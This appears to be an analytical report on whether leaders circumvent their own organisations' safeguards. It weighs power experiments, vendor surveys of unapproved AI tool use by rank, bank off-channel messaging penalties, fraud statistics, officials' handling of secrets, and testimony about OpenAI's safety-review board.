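The result for discretion is fragile. The researchers excluded 14 leaders because their sessions were so small that leaders and followers could have worked out who was who. When they included these leaders, the effect of having more options was no longer significant. The researchers suggest that leaders who can identify their followers may behave less selfishly. This is plausible, but they did not set out to test it.

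The fourth option also paid much more than the other three, so the experiment can't separate the effects of wider discretion from those of greater temptation. The two are also hard to separate in a company. An executive who can have her laptop exempted from a filter has a valuable option that an analyst lacks.

Random assignment gave both groups a similar mix of characters, so the difference between 25% and 51% must come from the options or from chance. Something about the individuals, perhaps their character, also mattered, because 36 of the 73 leaders with the most tempting choice turned down both selfish options. The paper's measure of selfishness correlated more strongly with the number of options (0.33) than with moral reasoning (−0.18). This suggests that discretion explains more than character, but the measure scores the generous choice as more selfish than the default. A short test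 of moral reasoning is also a poor guide to a person's whole character.

### Power as an amplifier

More recent work suggests that power may strengthen whatever a person is already inclined to do. In *Power can increase but also decrease cheating depending on what thoughts are validated* (2024), Lamprinakos, Santos and colleagues asked 308 Greek university students to list either three positive or three negative thoughts about cheating. The students then recalled a time when they had either high or low power, and rated how likely they would be to cheat on a partner, on a scale from 1 to 9.

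Power had no overall effect on intentions to cheat. But among students who had recalled having power, these intentions averaged 4.8 after positive thoughts and 2.5 after negative ones. The gap was much smaller among those who had recalled lacking power. The researchers' explanation is that power makes people more confident, and that people mistake this for confidence in whatever they are thinking.

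A second experiment tested actual cheating. The researchers paid 345 people online for solving puzzles, then pretended that a computer fault had lost the scores and asked participants to report their own. Again, power increased cheating among people who had first thought favourably about cheating and reduced it among those who had thought unfavourably about it.

These experiments relied on the disputed recall method, and a third of the students in the first one had no partner. If the finding holds, though, it would fit well with neutralization theory, the theory that people break rules after finding an excuse. An executive who already believes the board's deadline justifies using a banned chatbot would trust that excuse more because of her position. An executive whose first thought was of a leak would be more cautious than her staff. Power would then make leaders' behaviour more varied, but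 not necessarily worse on average.

### From students to executives

These students thought about power for only a few minutes. Holding it for years, as executives do, might strengthen the effect, or it might give leaders a sense of responsibility that offsets it. Research on real hierarchies helps only a little. *Power increases infidelity among men and women* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2011) found more infidelity among people higher up in organisations. (Stapel also co-authored this paper, and Tilburg's repository marks it as not fraudulent.) But senior people may simply have more opportunities to be unfaithful, and a survey can't show whether power changed them.

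The offences also differ. Someone who lies about a dice roll gains a few lottery tickets, breaks no written rule and leaves no trace. A leader who bypasses a security control usually breaks a rule that she helped to write, and often believes that she is doing it for the company. That motive could matter a great deal, because Giurge and colleagues cite research by Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky in which power increased lying for personal benefit but reduced it when the lie would benefit others. The executive with her board paper benefits both herself and the company, so we can't clearly predict her behaviour from this research.

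A lack of power doesn't guarantee honesty either. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* (Li, Chen and Hildreth, 2022) found that people with less power lied more to promote themselves. Junior staff who need to impress their managers may have reasons for rule-breaking that an executive doesn't have.

The laboratory evidence is therefore too weak to support a claim that power makes leaders break their own safeguards. For a company deciding what to restrict, how much discretion people have is a better guide than power, partly because the company can change what people are able to do much more easily than it can change their character. The company should therefore also worry about people who aren't leaders, such as an engineer who has no subordinates but has a great deal of discretion because she can access a model's weights.

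## Surveys of executives who use unapproved AI tools

Since 2025, several companies have surveyed employees about whether they use unapproved AI tools at work. Unlike most of the experiments on power, these surveys cover people with real authority, including some top executives. In most of them, senior staff reported more unapproved use than junior staff did. But nearly all the sponsors sell a remedy for it, and some of the best-known statistics seem to contradict each other.

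### Use by rank

TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security* has the fullest breakdown. TrustedTech, which sells Microsoft's cloud services, and the polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,001 employees in March 2026, half in the UK and half in the US, and compared decision-makers with the employees below them.

| Answer | Decision-makers | Less senior employees |
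|---|---|---|
| Uses unapproved AI tools | 65% | 31% |
| Worries about shadow AI in the organisation | 56% | 31% |
| Believes the employer monitors their AI use | 42% | 23% |
| Would keep using AI tools despite a ban and disciplinary action | 37% | 19% |

Unapproved use was 73% in the C-suite (executives with titles such as chief financial officer) and 36% among entry-level staff. The average for everyone below decision-maker level was 31%, so some employees between entry level and decision-maker level must have reported less use than entry-level staff. TrustedTech's description of use as rising "almost perfectly with seniority" therefore can't be quite right.

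The overall figure of 48% is also easy to misread. It is midway between 65% and 31%, which implies that about half the respondents were decision-makers, a share few companies match. If decision-makers made up a tenth of a workforce and each group answered as it did in the survey, the overall figure would be 34%, and about four in five users of unapproved tools would not be decision-makers.

TrustedTech argues that senior leaders know shadow AI is a problem, believe they may be monitored, and use it anyway. The survey totals only partly support this. If 65% of decision-makers use unapproved tools and 56% are worried, the two groups add up to 121%, so at least 21% must be in both. By the same arithmetic, at least 7% must both use the tools and believe they may be monitored. The real overlaps could be much larger, but if they are close to these minimums, most of the worried leaders don't use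 the tools.

TrustedTech concludes that a ban aimed at the C-suite largely wouldn't hold, but 63% of decision-makers did not say they would defy one. Among people who use unapproved tools, decision-makers may also be no more likely to defy a ban than less senior employees. If everyone who would defy a ban already uses unapproved tools, then 57% of the decision-makers who use them would defy one (37 of every 65), compared with 61% of the less senior users (19 of every 31).

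A survey by Cybernews, a security news site, found an even higher figure among senior staff. According to TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work*, 93% of executives and senior managers said they used unapproved tools, compared with 73% of managers and 62% of professionals. MarketingProfs reports that the survey covered 1,003 employed US adults in August 2025. Executives are a small part of any general sample of workers, so the 93% may come from only a few dozen people.

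### The reasons leaders give

TrustedTech also published the five reasons decision-makers most often gave for using unapproved tools. The two most common were about the tools, with 29% citing limited access to approved tools and 28% finding unapproved ones more efficient. The other three were worries about being watched or judged: 24% worried that the organisation would see how often they used AI and that this could affect their career, 23% that using AI more would raise doubts about their abilities, and 23% that their manager would monitor them.

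TrustedTech argues that the top reasons "aren't really about preference or convenience" and have more to do with the fear of being watched. Yet the two most common reasons are about access and efficiency. The five percentages add up to 127%, so respondents could evidently give more than one reason. Depending on how the answers overlap, from 24% to 70% gave at least one reason about being watched or judged, and from 29% to 57% gave at least one about tools. The published figures therefore don't show which concern is more common.

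The two kinds of reason call for different remedies. An executive who lacks a good approved chatbot needs to be given one. An executive who fears for her reputation might avoid even an excellent approved chatbot if it logs every question under her name, and a plan to review leaders' logs could give her another reason to avoid it. TrustedTech calls the benefit she gets from a private account "an off-the-record productivity boost".

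Respondents may prefer to blame the tools or the monitoring, as in the interviews behind the compliance budget. Feeling entitled to ignore the rule is not among the top five reasons, but few people would admit that to a pollster. TrustedTech gives these reasons only for decision-makers, so they can explain why some leaders use unapproved tools, but not why leaders would use them more than their staff.

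Confidence may be another reason. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports that, in the same survey, nearly 78% of decision-makers felt confident using AI in their role, compared with 43% of less senior employees. In a separate survey, the security company UpGuard found that workers who said they understood AI security requirements were more likely to use unapproved tools regularly. UpGuard explains that people who know more about the risks trust their own judgment over company policy. But people who use AI a lot are also likely to learn more about it, so their knowledge could result from heavy use rather than cause rule-breaking.

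### UpGuard's conflicting figures

UpGuard's (2025) press release seems to contradict itself. It reports that 68% of security leaders use unauthorised AI tools, compared with eight in ten employees, which would make the leaders less likely to use them. But it also reports that senior leaders are 50% more likely to use such tools.

The first conflict arises because the 68% figure covers security leaders who use unapproved tools in their daily work, while the eight-in-ten figure also covers employees who use them only occasionally. CIO Dive gives enough detail to compare the two groups on the same basis.

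| Group | Any unapproved use | Regular unapproved use |
|---|---|---|
| Security leaders | About 90% | 68% |
| Workers | More than 80% | About 50% |

Security leaders scored higher than workers on both measures, and the gap was much larger for regular use. The comparison is rough because the two groups come from separate surveys. The 542 security leaders worked at companies with more than 200 employees in North America, India and the Asia-Pacific region. The 1,020 workers lived in the US and the UK, and UpGuard recruited them through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Some of the gap could come from differences in country, employer or recruitment.

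The second conflict concerns executives in general. CIO Dive reports that they had the highest rate of regular use, while mid-level managers and junior employees had the highest rates of overall use. iStart's *Shadow AI* makes clear that the "50 percent more likely" refers to regular use. Both findings can be true if junior employees are more likely to try an unapproved tool once or twice. Suppose that 60 out of 100 executives use such tools regularly and 15 occasionally, while 40 out of 100 junior employees use them regularly and 45 occasionally. The executives are then 50% more likely to be regular users, yet only 75 of them use the tools at all, compared with 85 of the junior employees. (These numbers are invented.)

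Whether executives or lower-ranking employees look worse depends on which risk a company is worried about. Regular use is probably the better guide to how much text leaves the company, and executives are more likely to be regular users. But a company concerned about a single disastrous paste would also care about occasional users, who are more common among lower-ranking employees.

### Old figures in new reports

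Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, announced in June 2026 that 69% of C-suite leaders put speed ahead of security when using AI tools, compared with 37% of frontline employees. The announcement, *Your Approved AI Tools Are the New Governance Blind Spot* (2026), says the company's own survey covered 300 chief information security officers, and a survey of that group can't measure the attitudes of frontline employees.

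Teramind's full report, *The Shadow AI Behavior Report* (2026), states that it combines Teramind's research with third-party sources. But its table of attitudes by seniority cites no source and marks the figure for managers, about 50%, as an estimate.

The other figures in the table probably come from BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft. Five months earlier, BlackFog (2026) had reported the same percentages as Teramind: 69% for presidents and C-level executives, 66% for directors and senior vice presidents, and 37% for administrative staff. Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 employees of larger UK and US companies for BlackFog in November 2025. Several less prominent numbers also match, including the 21% of employees who think their employer would overlook unapproved AI if the work gets done on time.

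These figures describe attitudes rather than actions. BlackFog reported who believes that speed matters more than privacy or security, but an executive can believe this and still use only approved tools. Even so, Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) takes Teramind's data to mean that leaders were the most likely to bypass AI policy. It then cites BlackFog as a separate survey with a similar pattern, although the Teramind and BlackFog reports almost certainly rest on the same answers.

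The same thing may have happened to the Cybernews survey. Teramind's web page *Shadow AI Has Become a Behavioral Data-Movement Risk* gives 93% for executives and 59% for employees. Both figures match those from Cybernews, but the page doesn't name Cybernews. Teramind's publications therefore add little independent evidence about seniority, though a reader could mistake them for confirmation of two other surveys.

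### Unapproved is not the same as forbidden

Estimates of unapproved use across the whole workforce vary widely. Neon Cyber, a security company, found in May 2026 that 39.6% of 227 US knowledge workers had "knowingly" used unapproved AI tools. Other surveys put unapproved use at 48% (TrustedTech), 49% (BlackFog), 59% (Cybernews) and more than 80% (UpGuard). The surveys used different samples and asked different questions. For example, the word "knowingly" excludes people who never checked whether a tool was allowed. Help Net Security reports that 14% of TrustedTech's respondents used AI at work without knowing whether their tools were approved.

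Executives could report more use of unapproved AI tools than junior employees simply because they know the rules better. An executive who signed the list of approved chatbots knows that hers isn't on it, so she tells the survey that she uses an unapproved tool, while a junior employee who uses the same chatbot may assume that the company allows it and say that he doesn't.

More importantly, the surveys overstate circumvention because using an unapproved tool doesn't always break a rule. TechRadar reports that, in the Cybernews survey, 23% of employers had no official AI policy, so their employees had no AI policy to break. In the same survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about their unapproved use and supported it. A manager's private support isn't a recorded exception, but using a tool with that support is very different from secretly evading a ban.

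Some publications instead measure shadow AI too broadly. *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, cites the 44% of employees who have used AI in ways that break company policy as a sign of how common shadow AI is. But an employee can break policy with an approved tool, for instance by entering customer records when the policy forbids it.

The surveys also don't identify which respondents set their company's AI rules. TrustedTech describes its decision-makers as the people who set policy, but a marketing director who decides on budgets may have had no say in those rules. UpGuard's security leaders come closest, since writing and enforcing such rules is often part of their job. Their high rates of unapproved use are probably the most relevant survey evidence on leaders who break their own safeguards, although UpGuard didn't ask whether they had approved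 the rules they ignored.

### Sponsors and self-reports

Each sponsor's advice fits what it sells. TrustedTech sells services for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and advises companies to configure Copilot properly and to promise in writing not to judge employees by their AI logs. Teramind sells monitoring software and advises companies to monitor in real time what employees copy, paste and upload. The two companies describe much the same behaviour but draw nearly opposite conclusions about surveillance. Sponsors also choose which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline, and an alarming result about executives attracts more attention than a dull one. This doesn't show that either company invented its figures.

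All the seniority figures rely on self-reports, and people usually under-report misconduct, even in anonymous surveys. Junior employees may under-report more than leaders do, which could explain some of the gap between ranks. In TrustedTech's survey, 51% of decision-makers said their workplace celebrated and encouraged AI use, but only 25% of junior employees did. A leader who thinks using AI makes her look modern has less reason to hide it than an analyst who fears looking lazy.

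### Leaders may simply use AI more

People who use AI more have more chances to use an unapproved tool. Heavier AI use among leaders could therefore produce a seniority gap in unapproved use even if leaders were as careful as everyone else. In the invented example below, people of every rank use an unapproved tool for 2% of their AI tasks and differ only in how many AI tasks they do.

| Rank | AI tasks per month | Share done with an unapproved tool | People who used one at least once that month |
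|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 60 | 2% | 70% |
| Manager | 30 | 2% | 45% |
| Junior employee | 15 | 2% | 26% |

The last column assumes that each task carries an independent 2% chance of using an unapproved tool, so someone with *n* tasks has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ of using one at least once. A survey would find the executives nearly three times as likely as junior employees to use them, a larger ratio than TrustedTech's. In reality, some people use banned chatbots repeatedly and others never do, which would make the gap smaller. The example shows only that a large gap needn't mean that leaders are less careful.

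The average executive in the table still sends four times as much work to unapproved tools as the average junior employee, so the company's exposure is about the same whatever the explanation. The explanation does matter a great deal to theories of why leaders break rules, because nothing in the example depends on power, entitlement or weak oversight.

The best available check on this is an academic study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, for which Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, about 32,000 of whom had jobs. The University of Melbourne funded the work with KPMG, which has a commercial interest in AI advice, but the university's researchers conducted the study independently.

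The University of Melbourne and KPMG study didn't measure use of unapproved tools by rank. Its closest measure is "inappropriate and complacent use" of AI at work, which combines breaking company policies with hiding AI use, trusting AI output without checking it, and putting less effort into work. Managers scored 62% on this measure, compared with 54% or 55% for the other occupational groups. The gap is far smaller than TrustedTech's, although the measures are too different to compare directly.

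Managers also used AI more than other employees. After adjusting for how often people used it, the researchers found that younger employees, people with AI training and people with higher incomes were still more likely to misuse it. They did not list managers among these groups. But they reported only differences above a minimum size, so managers may still have misused AI slightly more than other people who used it as often. A gap of seven or eight points might have been too small to report even before the adjustment. The study offers little evidence that being a manager makes people much more careless with AI.

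The results for income suggest that something connected with status may matter after all, since many senior people are high earners. Among high earners, 70% reported inappropriate or complacent use, compared with 53% of middle earners and 47% of low earners. High earners were also more likely to break AI policies specifically, and heavier use did not fully explain the differences. The researchers suggest that expertise or seniority may give people a feeling of "license to decide how best to use AI", but the survey didn't test this explanation. The hypocrisy experiments similarly suggested that people who feel they deserve their power excuse themselves more readily. Age complicates the link with seniority, because 65% of employees under 35 reported inappropriate or complacent use, compared with 41% of those aged 55 and over, and top executives are rarely under 35.

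### Frequency and harm

The surveys show that unapproved AI use is common among senior people. A majority of the leaders in each of the TrustedTech, Cybernews and UpGuard surveys admitted to it, and wherever a survey measured regular use, it was at least as common among leaders as among their staff. The size of the gap is much less certain. TrustedTech's figure for decision-makers is about twice that for less senior employees, while UpGuard found slightly less overall use among executives than among the people below them. These surveys don't support the assumption that leaders follow a company's AI rules better than everyone else.

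The surveys provide much less evidence about harm than about how many executives use unapproved tools. TrustedTech argues that leaders put their most sensitive work, such as strategy discussions and draft board papers, into consumer chatbots. This is plausible because executives handle more of this material, but the survey counted people who used unapproved tools, not the documents they entered. It therefore counted an executive who asked a chatbot to shorten a birthday speech the same as one who pasted in the terms of a secret acquisition.

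In the Cybernews survey, three-quarters of the people who used unapproved tools said they might have shared sensitive information. BlackFog found that 33% of employees had shared research or data sets with unapproved tools and 23% had shared financial or sales data. These figures aren't broken down by rank, so leaders' share of the exposure is unknown. Because the pollsters didn't track the information after it left the company, they can't say whether a chatbot provider kept it, whether anyone else saw it, or whether the company lost anything as a result.

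## Enforcement records and official investigations of senior people

Official cases are better evidence of what senior people did than surveys are, because investigators can ask to see executives' phones, while pollsters have to rely on what executives say about which tools they use. The cases are worse evidence than surveys of how common the behavior is, because investigators choose whom to examine, often partly on the basis of rank.

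### Bankers' missing messages

In the US, a firm that trades securities for itself or its clients must keep every message it sends or receives about that business for at least three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces this rule, relies on the messages when it investigates fraud. Large banks set up approved channels that they could monitor and archive, and told staff not to discuss business by personal email, text message or WhatsApp. Many bankers still discussed business in these ways, and regulators call such messages "off-channel communications".

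JPMorgan's securities business settled first, in December 2021, when it admitted the facts and agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. In September 2022 eleven more banking groups settled with the SEC and with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. According to American Banker's *The WhatsApp record-keeping violations that brought banks $1.8B in fines*, the conduct was much the same at all eleven. The SEC (2022) and the CFTC announced these penalties:

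| Bank | SEC penalty | CFTC penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | $125 million | $100 million |
| Barclays, Citigroup, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, UBS (each) | $125 million | $75 million |
| Nomura | $50 million | $50 million |
| Jefferies | $50 million | $30 million |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | $10 million | $6 million |

The SEC had begun a sweep of the industry a year earlier, in which banks collected messages from the personal phones of selected staff. It asked Goldman Sachs for data on about 30 senior people and found that all of them had used off-channel messages to some extent (*In the Matter of Goldman Sachs & Co. LLC*, 2022). The SEC (2022) found the same for nearly all of about 30 people at Bank of America.

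A sample of 30 phones can support a strong conclusion if it is random. If one in ten of Goldman's senior staff had followed the rules, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). But the SEC didn't explain how it chose the 30, and a single text about business was enough to count as breaking the rules. Some people sent far more, including one managing director with a global role in Goldman's investment bank who exchanged thousands of off-channel business messages, some of them with junior employees the director supervised.

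The SEC found violations at every level of Goldman but gave no separate figure for junior staff, so these findings don't show that senior bankers behaved worse than junior ones. Everyone in the senior sample was involved, so the junior rate can't have been higher, but it may well have been the same.

The cases show that people who enforced the ban were breaking it. At Bank of America they included dozens of managing directors and senior supervisors whose job was to implement the bank's policies and check that others followed them. Many of them probably didn't set the rules, since enforcing a ban doesn't require the power to change it, and nobody at the bank could waive the federal rule behind it. Both banks required all employees, including supervisors, to attest every year that they were complying, but neither had a proper system for checking whether supervisors were.

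### The desk head who switched to Signal

The CFTC's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.* gives the fullest account of one leader's behaviour, though the bank neither admitted nor denied that account. The leader ran a trading desk whose members had texted about business on their own phones since at least 2015. He regularly deleted his messages and reminded them to do the same. From 2020 the bank gave traders phones they could use to text within the rules, but they kept using their own.

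In March 2021, when the bank already knew the CFTC was investigating some of the desk's trading, he started a group chat with three subordinates on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had one of them set the messages to disappear after a day. He also asked two outside brokers to delete their messages and move to Signal.

CFTC staff raised the matter with the bank in May. The desk head then turned off the automatic deletion and began telling his traders to use approved channels. But the group sent about 250 more messages on Signal by early August, including requests for him to approve particular trades. He kept running the desk until he resigned in 2022.

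This is close to what auditors call management override, because he used his authority over his traders to stop them from leaving a record. The case also shows that a bank may know about a problem without fixing it. Bank of America had reviewed eleven employees for similar conduct in 2018, and it admitted that the review found, among other things, hundreds of off-channel messages from a co-head of global rates trading. Yet the CFTC first heard about the off-channel messages from a third party. At Goldman, the CFTC likewise came across the practice while investigating something else.

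### What the SEC ordered

Each bank had to hire an outside compliance consultant on terms that made the consultant unusually independent of the bank. Goldman couldn't dismiss its consultant without the SEC's written approval, and the consultant couldn't take other work from Goldman until two years after the engagement ended. If they couldn't settle a disagreement about a recommendation within 60 days, the consultant's decision was final. The consultant also had to assess the bank's progress after a year.

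The consultant had to review policies, training and surveillance, and ensure that staff certified their compliance in writing every quarter. The SEC also told the consultant to estimate how likely staff were to use the new approved messaging tools, rather than assuming that better technology would solve the problem. The consultant also had to examine how the bank tracked use of the tools and look at restrictions on personal phones, for instance on trading floors.

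The consultant also had to find out who had broken the rules and why, and whether the bank had punished people consistently across ranks. The answers would be some of the best evidence on why leaders break their own safeguards. But the SEC usually keeps the consultants' reports confidential, partly because it fears that publishing them would discourage cooperation.

*American Banker* reports that Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank also disciplined individual employees, with measures up to dismissal. In January 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Morgan Stanley had also fined staff between a few thousand dollars and more than $1 million, depending partly on seniority. A personal fine changes a banker's incentives in a way that a fine paid by shareholders may not.

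### Compliance since 2022

Public evidence on whether bankers now follow the rules is thin. Because of the SEC's order, Bank of America's securities business needed permission to remain a member of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The bank told FINRA that it had held disciplinary reviews of all current employees identified in the SEC's inquiry, and that it was meeting all the SEC's terms. It had also started producing regular reports on employees who weren't using their company phones. This is a clever check, because a banker who isn't using a company phone may be texting clients from another one.

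FINRA approved the application in January 2024 (*In the Matter of the Continued Membership of BofA Securities, Inc*, 2024). The bank itself supplied the account of the remedies. In April 2023, a routine FINRA examination had found that the bank lacked controls to supervise the electronic messages of some committee members who might have inside information. FINRA didn't report that anyone had exploited this gap.

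Meanwhile, the SEC settled with 16 other firms in one round in 2024, including Northwestern Mutual, where Compliance Week reports that a senior executive was involved. Another round, in August 2024, cost 26 firms $393 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Collects $390 Million in Latest Crackdown on 'Off-Channel' Communications*. These settlements show that the practice was widespread in the industry, but not whether the original banks improved.

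The case of Qatalyst, an investment bank, suggests that approved tools and clear instructions may not be enough to prevent violations. Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) recounts that Qatalyst had warned staff about unapproved communication methods in 2008 and set up an archived texting system in 2017, yet still had violations, which it reported itself. The SEC required the bank to admit them but imposed no fine. Similarly, Deutsche Bank had approved a monitored version of WhatsApp, but some employees also used unmonitored accounts.

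After the Qatalyst settlement, two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, publicly questioned the agency's approach. In January 2025 the SEC announced settlements with twelve more firms, worth over $63 million, and later that month Uyeda became acting chair. In April 2025 FINRA asked its members whether it should modernise its own rules, including those on keeping digital messages. Given these changes, a fall in settlements would be poor evidence that bankers had stopped texting, because regulators could equally have stopped looking for violations.

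### Large losses are not frequent offences

Fraud is more serious than texting a client, and the best-known statistics on it seem to show that leaders are the worst offenders. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases of people defrauding their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Investigators closed all of them between January 2024 and September 2025, according to the accounting firm PBMares.

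ACFE's *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026) shows a median loss of $50,000 when an employee committed the fraud and $475,000 when an owner or executive did. The second figure is 9.5 times the first, up from 7.7 times in ACFE's *2024 Report to the Nations* (2024), in which the medians were $60,000 and $459,000.

More than half of the frauds in the 2026 study occurred because the organisation lacked controls or because someone overrode them. The 2024 edition attributed 32% of cases to missing controls and 19% to override. The 19% covers perpetrators of every rank, so it doesn't measure how often executives override controls.

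A median loss measures the damage a typical fraud does, not how many executives commit fraud. Executives can authorise larger payments and are better able to hide them, so their frauds would cost more even if executives committed fraud no more often than other employees. Frauds that stay hidden longer cost victims more. In the 2026 data, frauds discovered within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*.

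To compare how often people offend, we would need the number of frauds at each rank and the number of people who hold that rank. The closest published figure is from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, which reports that 10% of the 2026 cases came from executive or upper management departments. Far fewer than 10% of workers belong to such departments, so this does look like a sign that leaders offend more. But it could also arise from the way that cases reach the study, as in this invented example:

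| | Employees | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who commit fraud | 2% | 2% |
| Frauds committed | 1,980 | 20 |
| Share of frauds that a professional examiner investigates | 5% | 50% |
| Cases in the study | 99 | 10 |

Executives make up 1% of the workforce but 9% of the cases, although they commit fraud at the same rate as everyone else. They are over-represented because companies are more likely to hire a professional to investigate a large fraud than a small one. The ACFE's methods may strengthen this effect, since in past editions of its report it asked each examiner to describe their largest recent case.

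The 2026 study could also under-represent fraud by executives. Tips exposed 43% of its frauds, according to Brady Ware's *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights*, and an employee takes a much greater risk by reporting the chief executive than by reporting a colleague. A company might also prefer to let an executive leave quietly. Among organisations that didn't refer their case to law enforcement, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. If professionals investigated only 5% of the executives' frauds in the example, the study would contain one, and executives would seem no more dishonest than their staff, or more honest if the rate were lower.

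### Three officials and their rules

Government investigations of individuals can show in detail what authority a leader had over the rule and what alternatives were available. The bank settlements and fraud statistics mostly lack this detail. Three cases involve people who were responsible for protecting secrets or computer systems.

John Deutch, who ran the CIA from May 1995 to December 1996, had a legal duty to protect US intelligence secrets, and the agency's rules confined classified work to secure systems. In February 2000 the CIA's inspector general reported that Deutch had written large amounts of highly classified material on government computers at his homes. The agency had set up these computers for unclassified use only, and they had been connected to the internet. Deutch knew about the prohibition and the risk, and the inspector general identified no exception that would have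 covered the files. As director, he was well placed to ask for a secure computer at home.

A technician found the files in December 1996 while checking the computers as Deutch left office. The inspector general criticised senior officials for not allowing a formal interview with Deutch and for having no proper process for deciding whether he should keep his access to secrets. The Justice Department declined to prosecute him in April 1999. That August George Tenet, his former deputy and the new director, suspended his clearances. President Clinton pardoned him in January 2001.

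The central question in the case of Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, was how far a leader's authority extends. On 15 March 2025 he used Signal on his personal phone to send the launch times, aircraft types and weapons for air strikes in Yemen, two to four hours before they took place. The chat had 19 members, including a journalist whom the national security adviser had invited. Hegseth's message largely repeated details from a military email marked secret.

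The Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG (2025), accepted that Hegseth had the authority to decide what the department classifies. Hegseth wrote that he had made this decision "in my sole discretion" and had produced an unclassified summary. But a separate rule banned using unapproved messaging apps and personal phones for non-public information, even if it was unclassified. The inspector general concluded that he had broken that rule, which applied despite his authority over classification.

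The messaging rule allowed exceptions only when there was an emergency or other critical need, official channels were unavailable or impractical, and the use served the government's interests. The second condition would have been hard to meet. A communications aide with access to secure and ordinary channels accompanied Hegseth at all times, and that morning the two of them were in a secure room at his home, where he also held classified conversations.

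It was less clear who could grant an exception. The rule, last amended three days before the strikes, let the heads of the department's component organisations approve one but set out no procedure. A 2023 memorandum had reserved final approval for the department's chief information security officer. A leader who wanted to use Signal could therefore have found some support for approving it himself. This is a good reason for an organisation to state plainly who can approve exceptions.

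The public learned of the messages because the journalist published them, and two senators then asked for the investigation. Hegseth declined to be interviewed or to hand over his phone. The department supplied a partial copy of the chat, but the messages about the strikes had already been deleted automatically, so the inspector general relied partly on the published transcript. Eight officials also told investigators that Hegseth had created several other Signal chats in which he allegedly discussed official business, according to News From The States.

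The consequences were slight. The report's only recommendation was about how a military command marks the paragraphs of its classified emails. A companion report, also from DoD OIG (2025), drew on seven earlier reports about the department and recommended better training for senior officials. Hegseth's spokesman called the findings a "TOTAL exoneration". Defense One (2025) contrasted that claim with the conclusion that Hegseth had broken the messaging rule.

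The ChatGPT uploads by Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting CISA director, differ from the other two cases because he had asked for permission. CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, had blocked ChatGPT, so he did not control this safeguard even though he headed a cybersecurity agency. The department also had an approved internal chatbot, DHSChat, which kept what staff typed inside the government's network. An exception for ChatGPT may still have been reasonable if DHSChat couldn't do the work. It is also unclear whether his permission covered the uploads.

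His uploads were also the only violation or alleged violation by the three officials that routine monitoring caught while the person was in office. Officials reportedly then assessed whether the uploads had done any harm. The department's sensors could detect the uploads because he was using its network, but would have missed them if he had used a personal phone, as Hegseth did to send his messages.

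### How people get into the record

Senators are unlikely to request an inquiry into a junior officer's texts. The inspector general who investigated Hegseth described the use of apps such as Signal as a department-wide problem, so his case is an example of a common practice that attracted attention because of who he was. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of the banks. Sidley's *Latest Wave of SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* notes that the SEC's later orders still emphasised senior employees and gave specific examples of their conduct, though they also mentioned junior staff. Someone who read only those examples would overestimate leaders' share of the texting.

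The rules also determine which conduct leaves a record. Bankers' texts became a scandal because the law requires banks to keep them. Executives at an advertising agency may text clients just as often without breaking any law, so no regulator counts their messages. The high rate of violations in finance could therefore be due more to an unusually strict rule than to leaders being more careless than those in other industries.

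Other leaders are missing from the record because they have destroyed the evidence or can refuse to provide it. Hegseth did not hand over his phone, and for nearly three months the trading desk's messages disappeared after a day. We know about both cases partly because outsiders came forward. Leaders whose contacts stayed silent don't appear in any official record, and we don't know how many there are.

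These distortions matter much more for estimates of frequency than for the narrower finding that leaders can break a rule for years while enforcing it on others, even in heavily regulated organisations that offer an approved alternative. A few well-documented cases are enough to establish that finding. To find out whether leaders break such rules more than their staff, a regulator could examine the phones of randomly chosen people at every rank and count how many of their business messages were off-channel. The SEC came fairly close to doing this with its samples of 30, but it reported only how many people had sent any off-channel messages.

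## Cases of leaders bypassing or rewriting safeguards at AI developers

Most public evidence on how leaders of AI developers treat their own safeguards comes from a lawsuit between rivals, companies' published policies, and their statements after something goes wrong. A published policy proves what a company changed. Sworn testimony is weaker because witnesses misremember and have interests of their own, although lying under oath is a crime. Some of the most serious suspicions are inferred only from the timing of events.

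### OpenAI's review board

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly abandoning the company's charitable mission. At the trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, witnesses testified about several disputes over safety reviews.

OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. It conducted at least some reviews jointly with Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which used the models in its own products. The reviews weren't very rigorous at first. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board of directors, testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she described the review board's methods as becoming "somewhat less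 slapdash" over time.

The earliest dispute dates from the winter of 2022. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors that the joint reviewers had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that the reviewers had approved only one. A false report to the directors doesn't itself bypass a review, but it would have hidden a bypass if OpenAI had released the other two enhancements.

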